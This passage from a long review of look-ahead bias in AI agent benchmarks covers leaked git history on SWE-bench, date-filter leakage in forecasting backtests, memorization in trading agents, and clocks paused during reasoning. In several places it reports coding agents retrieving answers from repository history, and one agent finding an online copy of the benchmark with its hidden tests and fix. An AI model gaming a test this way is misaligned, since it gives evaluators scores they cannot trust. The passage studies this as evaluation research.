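| Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | −6.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | −3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | −3.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | −0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | +0.5 |

The other 11 models' scores changed by less than two points either way. Qwen3-Coder Next is the clearest case of a misleading score. It scored 13 points above its developer's published figure of 44.3% on the public repositories, and about a point below that figure on the sanitized ones.

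Opus 4.6's score fell almost seven points here but less than one in Cursor's study. The two studies used different harnesses and prompts, and both found that prompts matter. Jain saw more attempts to retrieve answers after telling a model to keep working without stopping. When Gupta and colleagues told Qwen3.6 27B to study a file's history before editing it, its score on the public repositories rose from 51.4% to 66.8%. Its score on the sanitized repositories under the normal prompt was 49.7%. Many programmers would consider that instruction good advice, so a team could inflate its score this way by accident. An evaluator also can't subtract the drop measured in one harness from a score obtained in another.

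Jain concludes that newer, more capable models retrieve answers far more often. When Gupta and colleagues removed the leak, scores fell more for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 than for their predecessors, which fits this conclusion. But Qwen3-Coder Next's score fell the most, and it was far from the strongest model without the leak.

SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed later history from the packaged environments they distribute, but Cursor had used older copies. Such clean-ups are easily left incomplete. According to *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), the code that built its environments had cleaned the Python projects but left the fixes in projects in other languages. After a full clean-up, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 multilingual tasks. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points and Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0, each in a single run.

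### Searching the past with today's web

Forecasting agents estimate the probability of future events, such as an election result or a drug approval. Outcomes can take months, so researchers often backtest these agents on questions already settled. The agent searches the web through a date filter that should exclude anything published after the as-of date.

Researchers usually grade the forecasts with the Brier score. If an agent gives an event the probability p, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then:

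Brier score = average of (p − y)² over all questions

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They set the filter to the day each question opened and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model graded each page from 0, for no relevant later information, to 4, for a page that reveals the answer. Google returned at least one page with major leakage, meaning a grade of 3 or 4, for 71% of questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. The grading model agreed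 exactly with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

The researchers then measured how much the leaks helped gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 93 questions that opened after its training data ended. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.24, the same as with no pages. With pages graded 3 or 4, the score improved to 0.108 according to the results table, or 0.10 according to the abstract. With only pages graded 4, it was slightly worse, at 0.129, probably because the pages graded 3 helped the model avoid misreading a single source.

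This experiment is close to a worst case. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model received only the leaky pages. An agent that had to find a few such pages among a hundred would probably gain less.

El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways later information gets past a date filter. The most obvious is that site owners update old pages. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter let through a missile database first published in 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. The page kept its old date but showed new content, like Siemens's income in the ordinary database.

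An old article can also have newer links around it. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose text was harmless, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages are misdated. One page, marked as last updated in 2020, described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking its stated date again would not have caught the problem.

The fourth way is harder to spot because the page doesn't state the answer. A question from 2021 asked whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a model could infer that the answer was no.

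A recent as-of date reduces the problem because pages have had less time to change. On Google, later information appeared in 46% of pages for questions from 2021 and 27% for questions from 2025.

Even if every page were old and unaltered, a search engine's choice of pages could still reveal the future. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020 and got mostly pages about US politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works, although the date only acquired that association in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous during the pandemic. The paper presents it as a strong hypothesis that today's search engine ranks old pages partly by what later turned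 out to matter, but nobody can confirm this by comparing the results with those of a 2018 search engine.

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, tested five models on 61 past questions, first with the open web and then with a language model removing later content from the search results. Scores fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100, and GPT-5.4's roughly halved, from 64.4 to 33.1. These drops give an idea of the combined effect of having no date restriction. Some of the drop may come from losing legitimate evidence, because the filtering model has the answer and removes anything that strongly suggests it. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe a case in which the filter removed a forecast of award nominations that had appeared two days before the announcement.

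### When looking something up is part of the job

Programmers search the web and read project histories every day. One could argue that an agent which finds a fix this way in two minutes has done its job well, and that blocking its searches tests it under conditions no user will face. Adams and colleagues have some sympathy for this view. They describe an agent that found a published program for a similar problem while working on a graphics task. They do not consider this clear cheating, since relating a new problem to a solved one is a basic engineering skill.

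Information counts as look-ahead if it would not exist in the situation that the score describes. When a company has a new bug, nobody has written the fix yet, but the documentation, the project's earlier changes and the solutions to similar bugs all exist, so the agent should have access to them. If the company instead wants an agent to carry known fixes over to an old version of its software, the fix does exist, and finding it is part of the work. The same run could therefore be a fair success as a test of carrying fixes over but involve look-ahead as a test of fixing new bugs.

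Jain reports that one agent found a copy of the benchmark online, including the hidden tests and the correct fix. Real tasks don't come with a public answer key, so this access is unrealistic regardless of when the page was published.

In forecasting benchmarks, reading the price in a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, is not look-ahead, because the price is public at the as-of date. But an agent that copies the price has not shown that it can forecast. Paleka and colleagues propose giving the agent past market prices openly and measuring how much its forecasts improve on them.

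Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, argue more generally that a success rate has meaning only relative to the information the harness gives the agent. In their tests on security bugs, telling the agent how to build and test each project raised the share of repairs that stopped the known crash by about 20% for C and C++ projects, and by much less for Go and Rust, whose build systems are more uniform. These instructions are not look-ahead, because a project's developers know them. Still, a user with a poorly documented C project should expect results closer to the success rate without them.

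### Remedies and their costs

For coding benchmarks, the closest equivalent of point-in-time data is a repository that keeps everything before the as-of date and nothing after it. The harness in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* does this by removing all history after the original bug report, and it also blocks the network. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a less precise method, which hides the whole history until grading and blocks the main code-hosting site, and warns that these measures may not be complete. Like the 75-day lag in the Siemens example, hiding the whole history removes information that people had at the time.

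Blocking the web has a similar drawback. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access for its tests, but acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages the agent can't read as a result. Blocking the code-hosting site caused problems for Adams and colleagues because other parts of the benchmark needed it to install software. They also told the agent not to copy existing solutions, which reduced the copying but didn't end it. A model that audits the runs afterwards can catch many of the remaining cases, but only the types it checks for.

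In forecasting, a frozen snapshot is the strongest protection against look-ahead short of waiting for real events. Wang and colleagues built an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before July 1, 2026, together with old versions of Wikipedia articles, and wrote 287 questions with that as-of date. Their search tool ranks pages using only statistics from the archive, which also deals with the ranking problem. Searching the archive improved the Brier score of GPT-6 Astra, a strong model, from 0.209 to 0.180 (converted from the index they report).

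A snapshot contains only what somebody collected. Adding screened pages from the live web improved GPT-6 Astra's score to 0.173, a small change that could be due to chance. Across the eight models, however, it roughly doubled the average gain from search on questions about technology, health and culture, where the decisive facts are often on company and regulator websites. Using live pages, even screened ones, brings back some of the risk of revealing later information, which the archive avoids. A language model without access to the question or answer judged whether each page was public before the as-of date. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, including some harmless ones with unclear dates. In a check of 3,087 pages, 14 passed the normal review but failed a more careful one because they disclosed later information.

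Neither method protects against questions whose inclusion in a backtest reveals the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a backtest run in 2025 that asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so only "no" could have been confirmed by then. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

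Private tasks let agents keep their normal tools, because the fix was never on the public web. Jain prefers them for this reason, though Cursor has an interest because it runs a private benchmark. The builders still have to remove later changes from the private repository. Outsiders can't repeat the test or inspect its grading, so they have to trust a company that may be selling one of the agents it ranks.

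Questions about future events are the only complete protection against look-ahead, since no page can contain the answer. But results arrive weeks or months later, and agents tested in different periods answer different questions, which makes their scores hard to compare. Chai and colleagues found that scores from their filtered replays correlated strongly with scores on a live forecasting leaderboard, so a team could reasonably use such replays during development and save live questions for its final claims. Coding has no easy equivalent, because an evaluator who gave agents unfixed bugs would have no reference solution and none of the tests that developers usually write alongside a fix.

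## Look-ahead through training data

A frozen archive or a cleaned repository controls what an agent can read during a test, but not what its language model learned beforehand. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to pretend it is January 2023 and estimate the chance that a country will enter a recession that year. If the model's training cutoff (the date its training data end) is in mid-2024, its training data probably show how the economy did, and the model can use that knowledge without any tools.

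Training data can point to the answer without containing the test question. An article about an emergency budget in late 2023 does this, for example, so searching the data for copies of the questions would miss much of the problem.

Models can recall such outcomes in some detail. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

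### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore information from after the as-of date. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model read company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling it to ignore later knowledge did not help. In another study the survey covers, instructions did not stop models from recalling exact values of economic indicators and stock indexes.

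To follow such an instruction, a model has to judge when each fact it uses became public. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) argues that models cannot do this reliably. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) adds that instructions fail when the forbidden fact is causally related to the prediction. For example, a model trained on text about the pandemic might rate airlines as risky when asked to assess them as of 2019, without mentioning a virus.

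Zhang and colleagues measured how much models still rely on knowledge from after the as-of date when instructed not to use it. They split each model's written reasoning into individual claims, looked up when each became public, and weighted each claim by its effect on the forecast. Claims from after the as-of date made up 5.2% of the total weight for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions that no model could have memorized, the figures were 0.2% to 0.6%. The shares are small, but they cover only the reasoning a model wrote down.

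### Skill, recency and leakage

Evaluators usually check for memorization by comparing a model's scores on questions resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the older questions, they suspect that it remembered the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison mixes three things.

Skill is the forecasting ability that the test should measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage a model has on questions about events soon after its training cutoff. For example, the knowledge of a model trained to the end of 2024 is more useful for predicting the politics of early 2025 than those of 2026. Leakage is knowledge of the outcome, or of later events that point to it. Recency and leakage can both make scores worse on later questions, so a drop could come from either.

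To show this, Zhang and Stadie tested five flagship models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized an outcome. They measured how far each model's Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, improved on that of a crowd forecast recorded before the outcome. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.

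GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Under the usual check, all four would have appeared to memorize answers. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which was not significant. Its cutoff was the latest, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to questions from that period, every gap was 0.017 or less, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The gaps therefore seem to depend on how much time the questions cover.

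More questions would not solve the problem. Call the error a model would have made with only legitimate information its honest error. Then:

observed error = honest error − leakage

A backtest measures a model's honest error only after the cutoff, when leakage is zero. Before the cutoff, it measures the observed error, which is the honest error minus any leakage. Since a Brier score cannot exceed 1, the average leakage can be as low as 0 or as high as 1 minus the observed error. For a model with an average Brier score of 0.15 before its cutoff, that range is 0 to 0.85. Adding questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not narrow the range.

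The upper end is implausible because it requires an honest model to be completely wrong every time. If the evaluator assumes the honest model would do at least as well as answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25, the interval shrinks to between 0 and 0.10. That is still wider than any of the gaps in the experiment.

Equal scores before and after the training cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage. If the older questions were harder, the error without leakage might have been 0.20 before the cutoff and 0.15 after it. Leakage that lowered the earlier error by 0.05 would then make the two scores equal.

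### How partial recall raises a score

Zhang and Stadie also model how a memory changes a forecast. In their convex-pull model, the memory moves the forecast part of the way from its honest value toward the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

As in the Brier score, the outcome is 1 or 0. The weight w is 0 when the model uses no memory and 1 when it recalls the answer fully. Subtracting the outcome from both sides gives:

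forecast − outcome = (1 − w) × (honest forecast − outcome)

Squaring both sides gives the Brier score with leakage, (1 − w)²b₀, where b₀ is the honest Brier score. The saving is the difference between the two scores:

saving = b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀w(2 − w)

Suppose an event happened and the honest forecast was 40%, so b₀ is 0.36. With w = 0.5, the forecast moves halfway to 100%, to 70%, and the score falls to 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75% of what perfect recall would have produced. Even w = 0.3 gives 51%, so a vague memory can badly distort a backtest.

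How much leakage lowers the score also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had been 90%, b₀ would be 0.01, and even perfect recall could lower the score by no more than 0.01. Leakage therefore has the most effect on questions whose outcomes were surprising and well covered in the training data, and an average contamination rate is a poor guide to that effect.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie deliberately introduced leakage. They further trained two copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the same text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. Both copies gained the same recent knowledge, so the difference between their scores measured leakage.

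The difference was about zero for questions without outcome documents and rose to 0.063 for questions with 64 copies. With 64 copies, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula's predictions fell within the uncertainty range in seven of ten groups. The largest error was on the hardest questions, where the model used less of its training data and the formula predicted too much leakage.

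### Measuring leakage with a cutoff or a control model

To separate leakage from recency, an evaluator needs information from outside the backtest, such as a known training cutoff. A sudden drop in scores at the cutoff points to leakage, because memory of outcomes stops there, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity.

The method assumes that performance without leakage changes smoothly and that the evaluator has the right cutoff date. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which the real cutoffs of 2026 models came three to six months before the dates their vendors stated. Even with the right date, the jump may be too small, because articles about the last few weeks before a cutoff have had little time to enter the training data. The method also measures leakage only near the cutoff and cannot correct scores on much older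 questions without further assumptions.

In the planted-leakage test, the jump was 0.052, about twice the true average inflation of 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model began to lean toward "no" on every question. This hurt its scores after the cutoff and made the jump look larger.

The other option is difference-in-differences, which uses a control model whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved, so its scores change over time because of recency alone. Suppose the audited model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.21 after it, while the control's rises from 0.20 to 0.24 on the same questions. The estimated leakage is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, and the corrected score before the cutoff is 0.17.

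The control can be less accurate than the audited model, because only changes in performance are compared. But without leakage, both models' performance would have to change by the same amount. A weak control that gains little from recent knowledge inflates the leakage estimate. With GPT-5 as the control, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate rose to 0.055.

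Frontier models showed little leakage. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with two newer models. Five models that looked suspicious under the usual check showed no significant leakage when compared with GPT-5. But the smallest effect these tests could reliably detect ranged from roughly 0.05 to 0.11, so some would probably have missed the 0.063 effect produced by planting 64 documents per question.

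Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that older models in its family had made before the outcomes were known, and found a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. This is fairly good evidence of leakage near the cutoff, though only 60 questions came from before that date, and jumps of up to 0.048 also appeared at dates with no cutoff. The earlier comparison may have missed the leakage because its newer control models could have memorized the same outcomes.

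The method also detected contamination that other researchers had already documented. On dated programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped at their own cutoffs by 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points relative to newer models. Zhang and Stadie found no significant drop at the other dates they tested.

### Alpha, beta and memory in trading agents

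A trading agent's return can be high because it remembers the period, because it picks good stocks, or because the whole market rose. Finance separates the last two with a regression:

return above cash = alpha + beta × (market return above cash) + other exposures + noise

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio split equally between an index fund and cash has a beta of 0.5, so when the market earns 10% more than cash, the portfolio earns 5% more without any skill in picking stocks. Alpha is the average return left after subtracting the return due to beta and the other exposures. If another portfolio with the same exposures earned 7% more than cash, its alpha would be 2%.

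Wang ran six models on three periods of the US stock market. Once a week, each agent could buy or sell from a list of 56 large companies, and its orders went through at the next day's opening price, with trading costs. The agent saw only headlines published before it decided, a precaution that matters a great deal. A simple rule for trading on company news earned 0.32% per trade when it could use any headline dated that day and trade at the close, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait until the headline was published and trade at the next opening price.

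Five of the six models traded in some runs with real names and dates and in others with them hidden. The sixth, Claude Haiku 5.5, traded only with them hidden. The regression included exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum. The table gives averages for the runs with hidden names, alongside results for an S&P 500 index fund and a simple trend-following rule.

| Period | Index fund | Trend rule | GPT-5.6 Luna | Luna's beta | Luna's alpha per year |
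|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally | 12.1% | 19.0% | 7.8% | 0.35 | 3.5% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6% | −5.9% | −3.7% | 0.29 | −3.0% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | 17.2% | 67.4% | 0.9% | 0.30 | −8.4% |

Luna's low beta explains its small loss in 2022 better than skill does. It held much of its money in cash, so less of it was exposed to the market.

None of the 91 runs across the six models had a significant alpha. Alpha averaged −2.3% a year, with an uncertainty range from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and other exposures accounted for 78% of the return's components by size. Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the agents' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, compared with the 50th percentile expected from no skill.

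A single run could easily have failed to show a real advantage, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year. The average over all runs is stronger evidence. The models ranged from a small Llama model to mid-size commercial ones, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

Luna had recalled the stock moves of 2022 well, but its forecasts from market data were no better when it saw the real names. In 43 pairs of runs from several models, showing names raised the return by 1.3 percentage points and beta by 0.21 on average. The main change was that agents held more stock when they saw the names. A model can therefore remember an outcome without using it, which corresponds to a w near zero in the convex-pull model. A recall test can show that leakage is possible, but it doesn't measure how much leakage raises a score.

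### When returns fall after the cutoff

In *Profit Mirage* (2025), Li, Zeng and colleagues tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021, and then in the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Ren and colleagues, citing this study, report that the agents' Sharpe ratios, which divide average return by its variability, fell by 51% to 62% after the training cutoff.

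Li and colleagues chose two periods in which the market rose by nearly the same amount, 13.8% and 13.4%, and compared the performance of five agents across them. The agents' Sharpe ratios fell by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCON), and their total returns fell by 50% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to memorized history.

The drop shows that the 2021 backtest was a poor guide to how these agents would perform in late 2024, but not how much of the difference came from leakage. By late 2024, GPT-4o's knowledge of the companies was about a year old, which may have contributed. Even with similar market returns, the two periods may have differed in volatility or in which kinds of stocks did well.

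Chance is another possible explanation. In Wang's benchmark, the uncertainty range for one run's Sharpe ratio was typically 3.9 wide, even though those runs lasted most of a year or longer. The periods in *Profit Mirage* lasted only half a year. All five agents also used the same model in the same two markets, so their declines are not five independent confirmations.

Li and colleagues also changed the news, prices and other inputs the agents received, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with memorization, but a model biased toward Nvidia would also ignore changed inputs. A control model could help separate leakage from the other causes, but its training data would have to end before April 2021. Models that old are so much weaker than GPT-4o that using one as a control would probably overstate the leakage, as using GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A suitable control would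 be easier to find if a recent model were tested on periods close to its training cutoff.

### Hiding or removing later knowledge

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) compared three remedies on 11 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model traded an S&P 500 fund over 2010–2020, which was covered by its training data, and over 2025, which was not. The table shows how closely the models' ranking in the 2010–2020 backtest matched their ranking in 2025, averaged over subsets of seven models.

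| Backtest on 2010–2020 | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.78 |
| Hidden names | 0.55 |
| Stronger instruction to ignore later knowledge | 0.48 |
| FinCAD, their own method | 0.85 |

Hiding names made the backtest a worse guide to 2025, perhaps because names also let a model use legitimate knowledge about a company. In one study that Ren and colleagues review, models inferred hidden company names and dates from small clues. In another, GPT-3.5 produced better trading signals when researchers removed company names from headlines, because the model's general associations with a company hurt the signals more than its memory of later events helped them. Scores with and without names can therefore differ for reasons other than leakage.

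FinCAD works on the scores a model gives to each possible next word. It runs the model once with the market data, and again without them, using a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers about that stock and date. It then subtracts part of the memory:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Here α is the strength of the correction, not a portfolio's alpha. Suppose "buy" scores 2 and "sell" scores 1 based on the market data, but they score 3 and 0 based on memory alone. With α = 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, and the preference for buying disappears. The method raises α on dates when the model is unusually confident about a particular stock. This is meant to leave general beliefs intact, such as the belief that Nvidia is a strong company.

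On five heavily covered stocks, FinCAD cut Qwen2.5-14B's backtest returns for 2010–2020 by 45% on average, and by 78% for Nvidia. Qwen's 2025 results hardly changed. Phi-4-14B's 2025 results did not change at all, but only because FinCAD had set α to zero on every day of that year, which turned the correction off. Phi's unchanged results therefore don't show that everything FinCAD removed from the earlier years was memory.

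The ranking evidence is also thin. Each model ran once per condition, and the improvement disappears without Qwen2.5-14B. Li, Wang and Ma describe the method as a partial remedy. It requires access to the model's internal scores, which many commercial services do not provide, and they have not tested it on frontier models.

Checking the date of each claim does not require that access. Zhang and colleagues propose TimeSPEC, which removes any claim that became public after the as-of date, searches for earlier evidence, and finally makes the forecast from the approved claims. For Qwen3.5-35B, a date-filtered search without these checks raised the weight of later claims to 13.1%, partly because some web pages leaked later information. TimeSPEC reduced it to 1.8%, while accuracy, measured as 1 minus the Brier score, fell only from 85.4% to 83.9%. The model's memory of later events could still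 affect how it weighs the approved claims, and the check would not detect this.

A developer can also train a model to avoid using information from after the as-of date. *TEMPO* rewards a model for accuracy only when no answer in a group contains claims from after that date, and otherwise rewards it for making fewer such claims. Their share fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. This measure, too, covers only stated evidence, and the training changes the model, so the result no longer describes the model that users have.

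Training a new model only on text published before the test period keeps out later knowledge. Instructions had failed to fix the problem in the experiment with the 2019 earnings calls, but models trained this way did not have it. Ren and colleagues also describe ChronoGPT-Instruct, a series with a separate model for each year. Its trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, against 1.53 and 1.76 for two models without a date limit. Dividing 0.95 by each of these suggests that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine, and the true share could be higher if the date-limited model is also weaker for other reasons.

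A study of ChronoBERT, another date-limited model, found only modest look-ahead when models predicted next-day stock returns from news. This is plausible because few articles record how an ordinary company's shares moved on a given day. The effect therefore varies by task, so the 51% to 62% drop from *Profit Mirage* is not suitable as a standard discount. Date-limited models help measure look-ahead in a task, but they cannot show how a particular frontier model would have performed without knowledge of later events.

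### Testing on new events

Live tests rule out both memory of the outcomes and tools that leak them. Testing on events after the training cutoff also rules out memory, provided the cutoff is correct and the tools don't leak later information. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat buying and holding over four months after their cutoffs. Buying and holding returned 0.4%, while several agents earned more than 2%. The agents also had smaller losses from peak to trough, but *StockBench*'s main measures do not separate stock picking from holding more cash.

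Four months in one market is also a small sample. In Wang's study, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. Running many copies at once averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but every copy still trades through the same rally or crash. The four months also stop protecting against look-ahead when testing models trained later, which may have read about them.

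## Delay: tests that stop the clock while the agent thinks

Pausing the environment while an agent computes gives the agent an unrealistic advantage, even if it knows nothing about later events. A decision that takes two minutes is then as timely as one that takes a tenth of a second. With a live clock, the environment keeps changing during the computation, and the agent may act on a situation that no longer exists.

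Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *System1-Arena* that most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support, coding and reinforcement learning pause while the model decides.

### Why most environments wait

The pause is often a side effect of how researchers write test software. In the usual design, found in OpenAI's Gym toolkit, the agent and the environment run in a single thread, so the program does one thing at a time. It gives the agent an observation, waits for it to choose an action, and then advances the environment by one step. Nothing in the environment can change during the wait.

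*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) changes two lines of this loop. The thinking step gets a time limit, and if the agent has no action ready when the limit expires, the environment applies a default action and moves on. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a shooter game for several agents, runs the environment and each agent in separate threads, so the game advances at fixed intervals without waiting for any agent.

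One advantage of pausing the clock is that the score doesn't depend on network traffic or how busy the model's servers are, so other researchers can reproduce it. Pausing also lets them study an agent's perception and planning separately from its speed.

### The formal difference

Researchers usually describe sequential decisions with a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. In the standard version:

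state at step t + 1 depends on the state at step t and the action chosen after seeing that state

Step t + 1 doesn't arrive until the agent has chosen, so t counts decisions and not seconds.

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, define a real-time version in which the environment advances by one frame at fixed intervals. At each frame, it applies whatever action the agent has submitted. If there is none, it applies a fallback, which is usually to do nothing. If the agent takes d frames to decide, then:

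state at frame t + d + 1 depends on the state at frame t + d and the action chosen after seeing the state at frame t

The states, actions, probabilities and rewards are unchanged, and setting d = 0 gives the standard process. A 2019 model by Simon Ramstedt and Chris Pal fixed the delay at one frame, while Muppidi and colleagues let the agent choose how long to think each time.

The experiments used game-playing programs that search through possible moves, not language models. Before each move, a small network decided whether to act at once or search for longer, up to four frames. In Tetris, this scored 45.6, against 27.6 for the best fixed search time, and the gains in Pac-Man and Snake were about 10%. In Pac-Man, the network tended to act at once when a ghost was close and to search longest when the ghosts were far away. A test that pauses the clock can't measure this skill, because the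 agent loses nothing by always searching as long as possible.

### Right when chosen, wrong when applied

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measure delay in two ways:

response latency = time of the response − time of the observation

action age = time the action takes effect − time of the observation

Action age is longer when a response has to wait for the environment's next update. In one of their games of Snake, the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. The model received the board at update 201 and answered with a left turn, which was safe at that moment. The answer took 824 milliseconds. By then the snake had moved one square down, and the left turn took it into a deadly decoy at update 203.

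The response latency was 824 milliseconds. If the model saw the board exactly at update 201, its view of the board was about 1,333 milliseconds old when the action took effect. An answer just over 157 milliseconds faster would have arrived in time for update 202, and the turn would have been safe.

Xue's trading simulator delayed every policy's orders by the same number of periods, but an AI agent's delay depends on how long its model takes to think. A benchmark that pauses while the agent thinks therefore gives the slowest models the largest advantage.

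### The same 50 tasks under three clocks

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 30 web tasks and 20 game tasks in which a late action can cause failure. In one web task, the agent must win a live auction without paying more than $3,600. In one game, it must steer a moving snake to five apples. The agent gets up to one screenshot per second, along with a list of the elements it can click.

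Tang and colleagues ran six models under three clocks. Their live clock advances the environment by the time the model actually takes, including delays from the network and servers. Their paused clock stops during computation and advances by one frame between decisions. Their token clock advances according to how much the model writes, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

delay in simulated seconds = n / (B × f)

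Here n is the number of tokens the model generates before acting, including its reasoning. f is the number of observations per simulated second, and B is the number of tokens the model can generate between two observations. The main experiment uses f = 1 and B = 64, so a 640-token answer takes effect after 10 simulated seconds, however fast the server is.

A live score depends on both how long a model reasons and how fast its provider's servers are. The token clock removes the effect of server speed, so anyone can repeat the test on different hardware. Wen and colleagues had used such a clock earlier and checked it against real time on DeepSeek's service, where the number of tokens explained 99.86% of the variation in running time.

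The table shows the share of tasks that two of the models completed.

| Model and reasoning effort | Paused clock | Token clock | Live clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |

The live figures come from the first of three runs, but the averages over all three are similar, at 15.3% and 12.7% for Opus and 27.3% and 24.7% for Gemini. Each task is worth two percentage points, so small differences could easily be chance, but Opus's drop from 70% to 14% is a difference of 28 tasks.

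At high effort, Opus lost 56 points under the live clock and 40 under the token clock, while Gemini lost 46 and 36. Long reasoning alone is therefore enough to cause large losses at 64 tokens per second. The extra loss under the live clock probably comes partly from network delays and the time the model needs to read each screenshot, which the token clock doesn't count.

The token clock is a rough substitute for real time. In a board game with a 10-second limit per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,501 tokens before its first move. This took 12.5 seconds on the live clock, so the model lost its turn, but the token clock would have counted 23.5 seconds. Wen and colleagues also warn that comparing models this way may be unfair, because each model divides text into tokens differently. A token from a small, fast model adds the same simulated time as one from a large, slow model.

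### When more reasoning helps

Under the paused clock, all six models did better with high reasoning effort than with low. Under the token clock, Opus lost 14 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 20, while Kimi K3 rose from 24% to 36%.

Tang and colleagues also describe the effect of high effort under the live clock as mixed. Their example of an improvement, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, rose from 6% to 8% in the first run, but its average over three runs fell from 13.3% to 10.7%. Of the nine models they tested at both effort levels under the live clock, six did worse on average at high effort and the other three gained less than 1.5 points. A team that chose its settings from the paused results would pick high effort for every model, which would be the wrong choice for most of them in live use.

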